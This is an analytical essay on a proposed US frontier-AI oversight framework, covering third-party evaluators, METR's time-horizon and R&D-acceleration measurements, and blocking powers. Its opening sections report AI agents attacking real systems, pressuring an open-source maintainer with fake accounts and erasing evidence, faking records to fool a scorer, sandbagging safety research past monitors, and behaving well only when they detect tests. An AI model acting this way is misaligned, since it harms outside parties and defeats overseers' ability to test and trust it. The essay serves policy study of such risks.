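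Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved its Mythos 5 model, which made 43 attempts. That is a rate of 21%, compared with 1 in 79 for all the other models together. With 43 attempts, the true rate for Mythos 5 on this challenge could be from about 10% to 36%, and it could be quite different on another challenge or with the safeguards on.

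In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When a user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and called the malicious part an accident, The Record reported. AISI found no real-world harm.

The institute then investigated why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated replications of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

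The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters for testing because an evaluator who only asked whether such an attack was acceptable would have recorded a reassuring answer. Confusion about where it was, the most charitable explanation, can account for some of the runs, but not for those in which the model could correctly state who would get hurt.

Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after an evaluation partner's misconfigured test had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. It identified two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's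 first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases, a January incident that the company discovered only in August, while collecting material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

These are not isolated cases. METR had documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported in July.

The June framework might not have required a report on either of the July incidents. Neither killed or injured anyone, so only the clause on models that deceive their own developer could apply, and it also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents, which faked parts of their records, arguably meet that test, although the company could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI itself. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic, so the clause probably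 wouldn't apply. Congress could also require developers to report any unauthorised attack by a model on an outside party, whether or not it succeeds.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers have long worried that a model might behave well because it detects a test. In the July incidents, the models attacked real targets while reasoning that nothing was real, so a similar inference seems to have led them to behave badly. This makes a good test result open to doubt, since the model may have detected the test, and lets a developer explain away a bad one by saying that the model treated the situation as a game.

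Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 98% but is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.2%, although it is just as likely to misbehave after release.

Newer Claude models may already be behaving better because they recognize tests. They attacked less in the replications than Mythos 5 did, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. An evaluator under the proposed law would have to answer the same question, which two expert groups with access to the same models could not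 settle.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that attacks people whenever it concludes they aren't real is still dangerous. But the advice doesn't help evaluators tell whether they can trust a good result.

Models can also perform below their ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. If a model did the same in a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator would underestimate its capability as well as its propensity.

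### An ability that developers want

The fourth risk in the June framework covers automated research only "in key domains", which Anthropic does not name. AI research is the main one, but the wording could also cover automated biology research.

Faster research hurts nobody by itself, so it appears on the list only as an amplifier of the other three risks. It mostly reduces the time available to prepare for them. Suppose the next generation of models will bring a new danger in 18 months and the defences take 12 months to build, which leaves six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, the danger arrives after nine months, three months before the defences are ready. AI can also speed up some defensive work, such as writing software patches, but it does much less to speed up vaccine trials or the replacement of old hospital equipment.

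Automated AI research increases the risk of loss of control in a second way. A model that writes the training code for its successor and helps test it could leave flaws in the code and the tests that its developers don't find. OpenAI's discovery of weak work that a model did not disclose is worrying because safety research would have to catch such flaws.

Failure on a test of this risk is hard to define. No developer needs its public model to help with a pathogen, so a company can remove or block that ability at little commercial cost. But the ability to write code and run experiments is much of what AI companies sell. A test that failed models for being good at AI research would fail every leading coding model, and would fail more models as the products improved.

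An evaluator who wanted to fail a model under the framework's standard of significant catastrophic risk would have to explain how the faster research leads to a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Two companies with equally capable models could then get different verdicts if one has people review all the code that AI writes for its next model and keeps its security ahead of what the model can do, while the other does neither.

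A high score should therefore trigger a requirement for the developer to show that its oversight and security are adequate for research at the new speed. A developer that couldn't show this would fail. Anthropic's own safety policy already has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which METR calls an early warning.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

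The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. For P to be 80%, (t/h)ᵇ must equal 1/4. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

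A 27-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer, who needs longer than someone who knows the project. It does not mean that a model can work unattended for that long or do everything a person does in that time. Models also do worse on messy work without a clear success criterion.

In November, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and is up to 27 hours for the best public models. That growth is fast relative to the six-month interval between risk reports in the June framework. Over six months, the horizon would double 1.67 times (6 / 3.6), growing by a factor of about 3.2. A developer whose best model had a 27-hour horizon at one report would be expected to have one of about 86 hours,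 or more than two working weeks, by the next.

| Interval | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, to measure one model's time horizon | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| Eleven weeks, METR's assessment at Anthropic | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Six months, between risk reports | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| One year, between reviews of which developers are covered | 3.3 | 10 times |

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which would put growth over six months between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon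 estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal proportional increases in time horizon represent equal progress. Fithian finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with early models. It matters less for the current trend, because outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship Fithian finds between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes.

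A more serious doubt is whether METR's time horizons hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of these horizons with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google, and OpenAI's horizon also grew more slowly than extrapolated. METR's own update partly supports this, since METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). AI research requires both choosing experiments and carrying them out, and models are apparently much better at the second when the experiment is well defined.

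### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test. METR sent a team to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to try to measure AI's effect on research directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

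The public part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution.

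Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

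Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. Publishing it would let other people judge the evidence, but they might still disagree.

Even so, outside review improved on what Anthropic had told the public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and considered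 a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have told how close Anthropic was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. He also notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised specialists too.

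On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis, but under the strictest version of the June framework, the agency could act on risk only if a report or evaluation found that a developer's models "as deployed" were too dangerous. An announcement like Anthropic's, that dramatically faster progress was coming, would give the agency no grounds to act.

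### A certificate or a warning

Amodei's first premise, that the risks are definite enough to regulate, has become stronger for loss of control since he wrote the essay. In June, he thought serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind the biological ones. A month later, agents from two companies were attacking strangers' systems without being told to. No test has shown a model causing a catastrophe this way, and the clearest cases occurred with safeguards off, in tests that asked the models to hack something. But regulators now have real examples of the behaviour they are supposed to prevent. The fourth risk, automated AI research, remains vaguer. Researchers can observe that AI is speeding up AI research, but the harm depends on what the faster research produces and how well the developer supervises it.

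The third premise, that tests can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones, is only half true for loss of control. Evaluators can fail a model on good evidence, and 9 bad runs in 43 would be enough. They can also pass a model that is too weak to do serious damage however it behaves, which for several years has been the easiest argument to make. That argument stops working as models get stronger. Evaluators would then have to certify a model based on its good behaviour, and nobody can yet tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them.

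For automated research, an evaluator today could not certify that a developer's speed-up is below twofold, because METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 even after eleven weeks inside the company. The evaluator could report that the warning signs are present, but such a report would have little effect under a law that requires a finding of "significant risk." Congress would do better to attach duties to the warning signs, such as closer monitoring of AI-written training code and more frequent reports. Anthropic already suggests that developers may need to report more often than every six months if progress accelerates. At the pace METR measured in November, they would have to report about every 16 weeks to keep the growth between reports to one doubling.

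## Who would test the models and what they would have to see

Amodei wants third parties to test the models, but the June framework would have the developer do much of the testing itself and report the results. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and say publicly whether it agrees. The evaluator's findings would therefore depend heavily on what the developer records and is required to show.

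### What developers would report

Anthropic would require each covered developer to test its models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. Each developer would also publish a safety framework describing the tests, standards and safeguards it uses for each risk and how it can change them. The developer would name the corporate officer primarily accountable for the framework and certify its compliance to the agency every year. A developer that materially misrepresented its compliance would face civil penalties. But each developer would write its own framework, and Anthropic proposes no minimum level of safety that a framework must meet.

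A developer would have to publish a system card when it releases a covered model for general access if the model is materially more capable in any of the four areas than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview, the model that changed Amodei's mind, but on a literal reading the rule would not have required one, because the company gave the model only to selected organisations and did not release it for general access.

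The risk report, due at least every six months, covers all the models a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the developer describes how it thinks harm could happen, what its models can do, and how much risk remains after safeguards. Under Anthropic's standard for the public version, a reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk about the same as someone who has all the developer's information.

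Anthropic's own August 2026 report may not have met all these requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although the June framework would require every developer to assess them. He still valued the report because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

Developers would report critical safety incidents separately, within 15 days of discovering an incident or learning facts that give them reason to believe one has happened. The report would go to the agency, other federal bodies and the national laboratories, and would be exempt from public records laws. Outsiders might therefore learn of an incident only if the developer or an evaluator mentioned it.

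Developers would describe their security publicly in general terms and give the agency detailed documents on request. They would have to run regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the company's systems, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they fixed them. Anthropic does not list the security documents among the things an evaluator must receive, so an evaluator who wanted to know whether thieves could copy a model's weights would have to ask for them.

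A developer could redact trade secrets from anything it publishes, along with information that would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security, and whatever the law requires it to withhold. It should redact only what is necessary and note the nature of each redaction. Developers could withhold a great deal as trade secrets, because their best evidence about their models often comes from data on how they train them.

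### What the evaluator would see

Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one evaluator. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review could have no major conflicts of interest. It would receive:

- the unredacted versions of the latest risk report and system cards
- access to the developer's most capable models
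- reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, stating whether the report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate and important, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially about the level of each risk. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

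Anthropic had already tried out much of this with METR. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's unredacted report under headings that included "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor". The June framework also uses both criteria.

The framework doesn't define "regularly" or require an evaluator to finish before a model's release. Suppose a company publishes a risk report in January and releases a much stronger model in February. The next report is due in July, so an evaluator might not publish a view of the new model until it had been on sale for five months or more. That is weaker than the regime in Amodei's essay, where a model that fails its tests should not be released. Anthropic also sets no minimum time for an evaluation, although it suggests that the agency could treat giving evaluators too little time or access as a violation.

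### METR's review of the August report

METR's examination of Anthropic's August risk report came close to what the June framework describes, at least for automated research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

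The evaluators also read the private version of the risk report. Brinsa adds that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements for that part of its work.

METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low but criticised the public report for putting the speed-up below two, the company's warning threshold. The private figures implied 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Even so, Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

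Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. It would probably also have satisfied the June framework, which requires only that readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Readers would have judged the risk low, as METR did, without learning that a warning threshold was so near. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to publish the range of their private estimates whenever that range includes one of their own thresholds.

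Anthropic heavily redacted METR's wider assessment of the company's research, including forecasts of how future models would perform. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

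Redactions had mattered much less in METR's other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, with a few stated exceptions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, and Anthropic redacted none of the review's text.

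The difference is probably because evidence about how a company speeds up its research is useful to competitors, while evidence that a model misbehaves may only embarrass its developer. The public will therefore tend to see the least evidence about automated research. The June framework would not change that, because evaluators would have to protect confidential intellectual property. The agency could read the evidence in confidence, but Anthropic never says that the agency would receive the unredacted risk report. The agency should receive it, under the same exemption from public records laws that Anthropic proposes for incident reports. For the November assessment, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it, which would be quicker.

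### Did anything change afterwards?

Anthropic's securities filing saying it had met the threshold came five days after METR's review but doesn't mention METR as a reason. According to Zinner, the company had warned in an amendment dated 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That was three days before the review, but METR's staff had by then spent weeks discussing the same data with Anthropic's researchers. METR's staff may have influenced the decision, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

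The practical effects are also hard to see. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy at this threshold calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and testing its safeguards more rigorously. These are the company's own plans, which no outsider can enforce. The system card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November, so the review did not delay that release, though a finding of low risk gave no reason to delay it.

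After METR criticised the section on automated research in the February risk report in an earlier review, Anthropic prepared changes to it. METR then published an updated review that took those changes into account, kept the original beside it, and promised another if the final wording changed its opinion. An evaluator can evidently get a company to improve its argument, but it is harder to get the company to change what it does with a model, and METR has no power to require that.

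### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rule applied to it.

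The June framework might not exclude METR on these grounds. Its ban on "major conflicts of interest" is broad enough to cover a former partner or flatmate, but it doesn't specify whether friendships and a shared building count. A strict rule would exclude many of the few people who can judge a frontier model's risks, because they have often worked or socialised with those who build the models.

METR's conduct in November counts somewhat against the charge. It told the public that Anthropic had understated its acceleration two weeks before the company's shares began trading, when a friendly evaluator had every reason to stay quiet. That is one case, and METR did agree with Anthropic on the level of risk. Gyges is on firmer ground about revocable authority. Anthropic decided what METR could see and on what terms, and the terms varied:

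| Evaluation in 2026 | What the evaluator had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Automated research (November) | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, internal data | Could redact anything non-public |
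| New terms announced in October | Access much like an employee's | No veto; can redact set categories |
| June framework | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to questions | None, but the evaluator must protect confidential information |

The October terms, which include embedding evaluators in the company, are the best METR has had. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But a company that grants such terms voluntarily can withdraw them after a hostile review. A statute would remove that option, which may matter more to an evaluator than any particular document on the list.

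### An agency or a market

Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection as evaluators. He calls the second option "regulatory markets". The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the idea for AI in 2019.

In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes. Amodei's evaluators would have the narrower job of assessing models, and the state would handle any penalties.

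The scheme works best where the government can see results. If it licenses two private regulators of factory safety, it can compare the injuries at their clients' factories after a year. AI catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose the models that a lax evaluator passes carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and those that a strict one passes carry 0.1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% for the first group (0.99⁵) and 99.5% for the second (0.999⁵). The government would most likely see no catastrophe from either group, even though one evaluator had accepted ten times the risk. It would have to judge evaluators by the quality of their work, which requires officials who could do much of that work themselves.

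### Evaluator shopping

If developers choose their own evaluators, they have a reason to choose lenient ones. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and calls it "evaluator shopping". Suppose five evaluators each have two developers as clients. If a harsh review drives one client to a more lenient competitor, the evaluator loses half its income.

Shopping for evaluators can do damage even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each competent evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing. A developer assigned one evaluator has a 20% chance of passing. If it can sound out three and hire the most favourable, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming their errors are independent. The framework would let evaluators publish their reviews, which protects against a developer burying a bad one, but not against informal conversations before anyone signs a contract.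 Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they approached would help.

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay only for the ratings it used. The agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later collapsed, though bad forecasts of house prices were also to blame. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the raters, but the final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea and did not adopt it.

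Company audits have the same conflict, since the client still pays the auditor. After the fraud at Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers had worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Amodei envisions a similar system, with private examiners under state inspection. But auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and inspectors can check whether they did. Nobody has written comparable standards for deciding whether a model might escape its developer's control.

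Anthropic suggests four remedies, all of them optional:

- **Ratings.** The agency could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning.
- **Random assignment.** It could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.
- **Pooled funding.** Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, or the government could pay.
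- **Cooling-off periods.** Evaluators' staff could have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

A pollution experiment provides good evidence for the second and third. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of factories auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. The researchers also had some of the readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their emissions.

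The second check is the hardest part of the experiment to copy. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure the smoke, and a second team can repeat a hacking test on the same model. But nobody can re-measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so for those judgements the agency would have to rely more on ratings, which depend on evaluators publishing their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this argument from her experience at METR, though she writes in a personal capacity. If an evaluator has to explain its evidence and methods, other scientists can tell whether it is competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Heavy redaction weakens this protection too.

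Pooled funding would prevent a developer from cutting off an evaluator's pay, but METR was already doing its reviews unpaid. It depended on developers for access, so a legal right to information matters at least as much as the source of the money. Cooling-off periods would answer Karpf's complaint that evaluators will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, but they would also deter some of the best candidates, who can earn far more at a developer and may not want to close off that option.

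### Are there enough evaluators?

No licensing system exists, so nobody can say exactly how many qualified evaluators there are. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three that the company works with: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. No organisation on the list is known for expertise in all four risks, so a developer would probably need at least two or three evaluators for a full review.

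METR's work in November allows a rough estimate of the staff a national system would need. Reviewing one risk at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If eight developers each publish two risk reports a year, and evaluators examine all four risks each time, they would do 64 such reviews, which would take 1,760 person-weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 38 full-time specialists. The true number could well be higher, because METR did not test the unreleased models itself and the estimate leaves out any checks before individual releases.

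The main obstacle is likely to be finding 38 people with the right skills who don't already work for an AI company, within six months of the law's enactment. Paying for them would be much easier. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, the total would be $19 million a year, or about $2.4 million for each developer.

Evaluators also have little time before a release. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, ran only a few of its own tests, and relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the system card appeared. It advised readers to consult its longer assessment for a broader understanding, because that assessment drew on much more internal information. A quick evaluation can detect a large increase in ability on well-defined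 tasks, but it leaves little time to question what the developer says about its safeguards.

Evaluators also need their own security, because they may hold versions of models without refusals, which attackers want. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, others had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The June framework would require protection in proportion to an evaluator's access. This requirement is necessary, but it would make it harder for small organisations to enter a field that already has too few evaluators.

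Governments also have some capacity to test models. Britain's AISI built the simulated networks that Mythos Preview attacked, and later investigated why Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their hacking skills and how easily attackers could hijack them. Both bodies can measure what a model does, but the June framework also calls for a judgement on a developer's overall position, including its safeguards and how it uses models internally.

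### Who should go first?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government has to examine models at first, because no healthy market of private evaluators exists, and should add accredited private bodies only once they can resist capture. The paper says these bodies could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only officials should decide whether the framework is good enough, because that is a public policy decision.

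Other reasons to begin with officials are that they have no client to lose and can compare what several developers tell them in confidence. They may also know from classified work which abilities matter most for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The 737 MAX, which Boeing's own employees helped to certify on the FAA's behalf, shows what can happen when a regulator delegates checks it doesn't fully understand.

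One argument for private evaluators is that they already have the expertise. METR spent years developing ways to measure automated research, and a government agency would struggle to match the salaries that people with those skills can command. Private evaluators are also less exposed to political pressure. An administration that wanted to favour one company could influence its own examiners more easily than it could influence several independent organisations that publish their reasoning. Amodei lists political favouritism among the abuses a law must prevent.

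Another reason to have several evaluators is that the science is still immature. Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outsiders can help most by producing new evidence. Several groups using different methods are likely to find more than a single agency would with an official checklist. On this view, the evidence can't support a verdict of "verified" from any examiner, public or private.

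These arguments are stronger for some risks than for others, so Congress doesn't have to choose a single design. Government testers are a natural first choice for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where they have secret knowledge and the tests are more developed. Private groups should probably lead on loss of control and automated research while the methods are still changing. In both cases, the agency could select the evaluators and pay them from a common fund starting on the first day. This would require far fewer technical experts than testing the models, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that evaluators would report their results more honestly.

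## When the government could block or withdraw a model

An evaluator who finds a model dangerous can publish the finding but can't keep the model off the market. In the June framework, Anthropic recommends certain fines and whistleblower rules whatever else legislators decide, but it only lists "possible approaches" for the power to block a model.

### Fines and whistleblowers

Anthropic wants any version of the law to prohibit developers from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about their compliance, evaluations and disclosures. The agency could also seek civil penalties from a developer that skips a required evaluation, publishes no safety framework or fails to report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and the developer's global annual revenue.

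Anthropic gives no percentage for the fines. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, compared with the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. But scaling fines with revenue works badly for a laboratory that relies on investors' money. If it spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has $50 million in revenue, the June framework would cover it because of its spending, but a 3% fine would be only $1.5 million. Congress could count research spending as well as revenue when it sets the maximum.

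Employees may be the only people who know that a company's published claim is false. Anthropic would require anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors. It would also ban retaliation against people who report to the authorities in good faith, as well as contracts that forbid such reports. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, explains how the ban on false statements would help protect whistleblowers. Existing laws protect people who report legal violations, but they may not protect an employee who reveals that the company broke a voluntary promise to run a test. Once lying about the test is illegal, those laws cover employees who report the lie.

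### Grounds and remedies

In Anthropic's main design for a blocking power, the agency would read the reports from developers and evaluators and could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
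- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

Except for the finding of catastrophic risk, the grounds for blocking or withdrawing a model concern the evidence about it rather than the model itself. Without these grounds, a developer could avoid a bad finding by hiring a friendly evaluator or none at all.

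The list leaves out some serious failures. Anthropic would require developers to follow their own safety frameworks and protect their model weights, but the agency could not block a model just because its developer did neither. The agency could step in only if the developer or the evaluator concluded that the lapse had created a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek to fine a developer for deploying models without adequately mitigating their risks, and to bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. "In extreme cases", the agency could also seek limits on the use of models already deployed.

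The ban on further models would probably worry developers most, since a company that releases a model every few months can pay a fine more easily than it can miss a generation. A developer could easily get the ban lifted for a minor violation, for example by publishing an overdue system card.

If an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model already on sale, the agency could fine the developer and hold back its next model, but the dangerous one would stay available unless the case was "extreme". Anthropic doesn't explain what would make such a risk extreme. Amodei's essay doesn't have this gap, because he wants unsafe releases reversed as well as blocked.

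### Limits on the agency

Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. It says legislators can choose and combine the remedies and safeguards depending on whether they worry more about dangerous models or overbroad regulation. The June framework therefore allows for many possible regimes, from one where an agency can withdraw a model by its own order to one where it has to win a lawsuit first.

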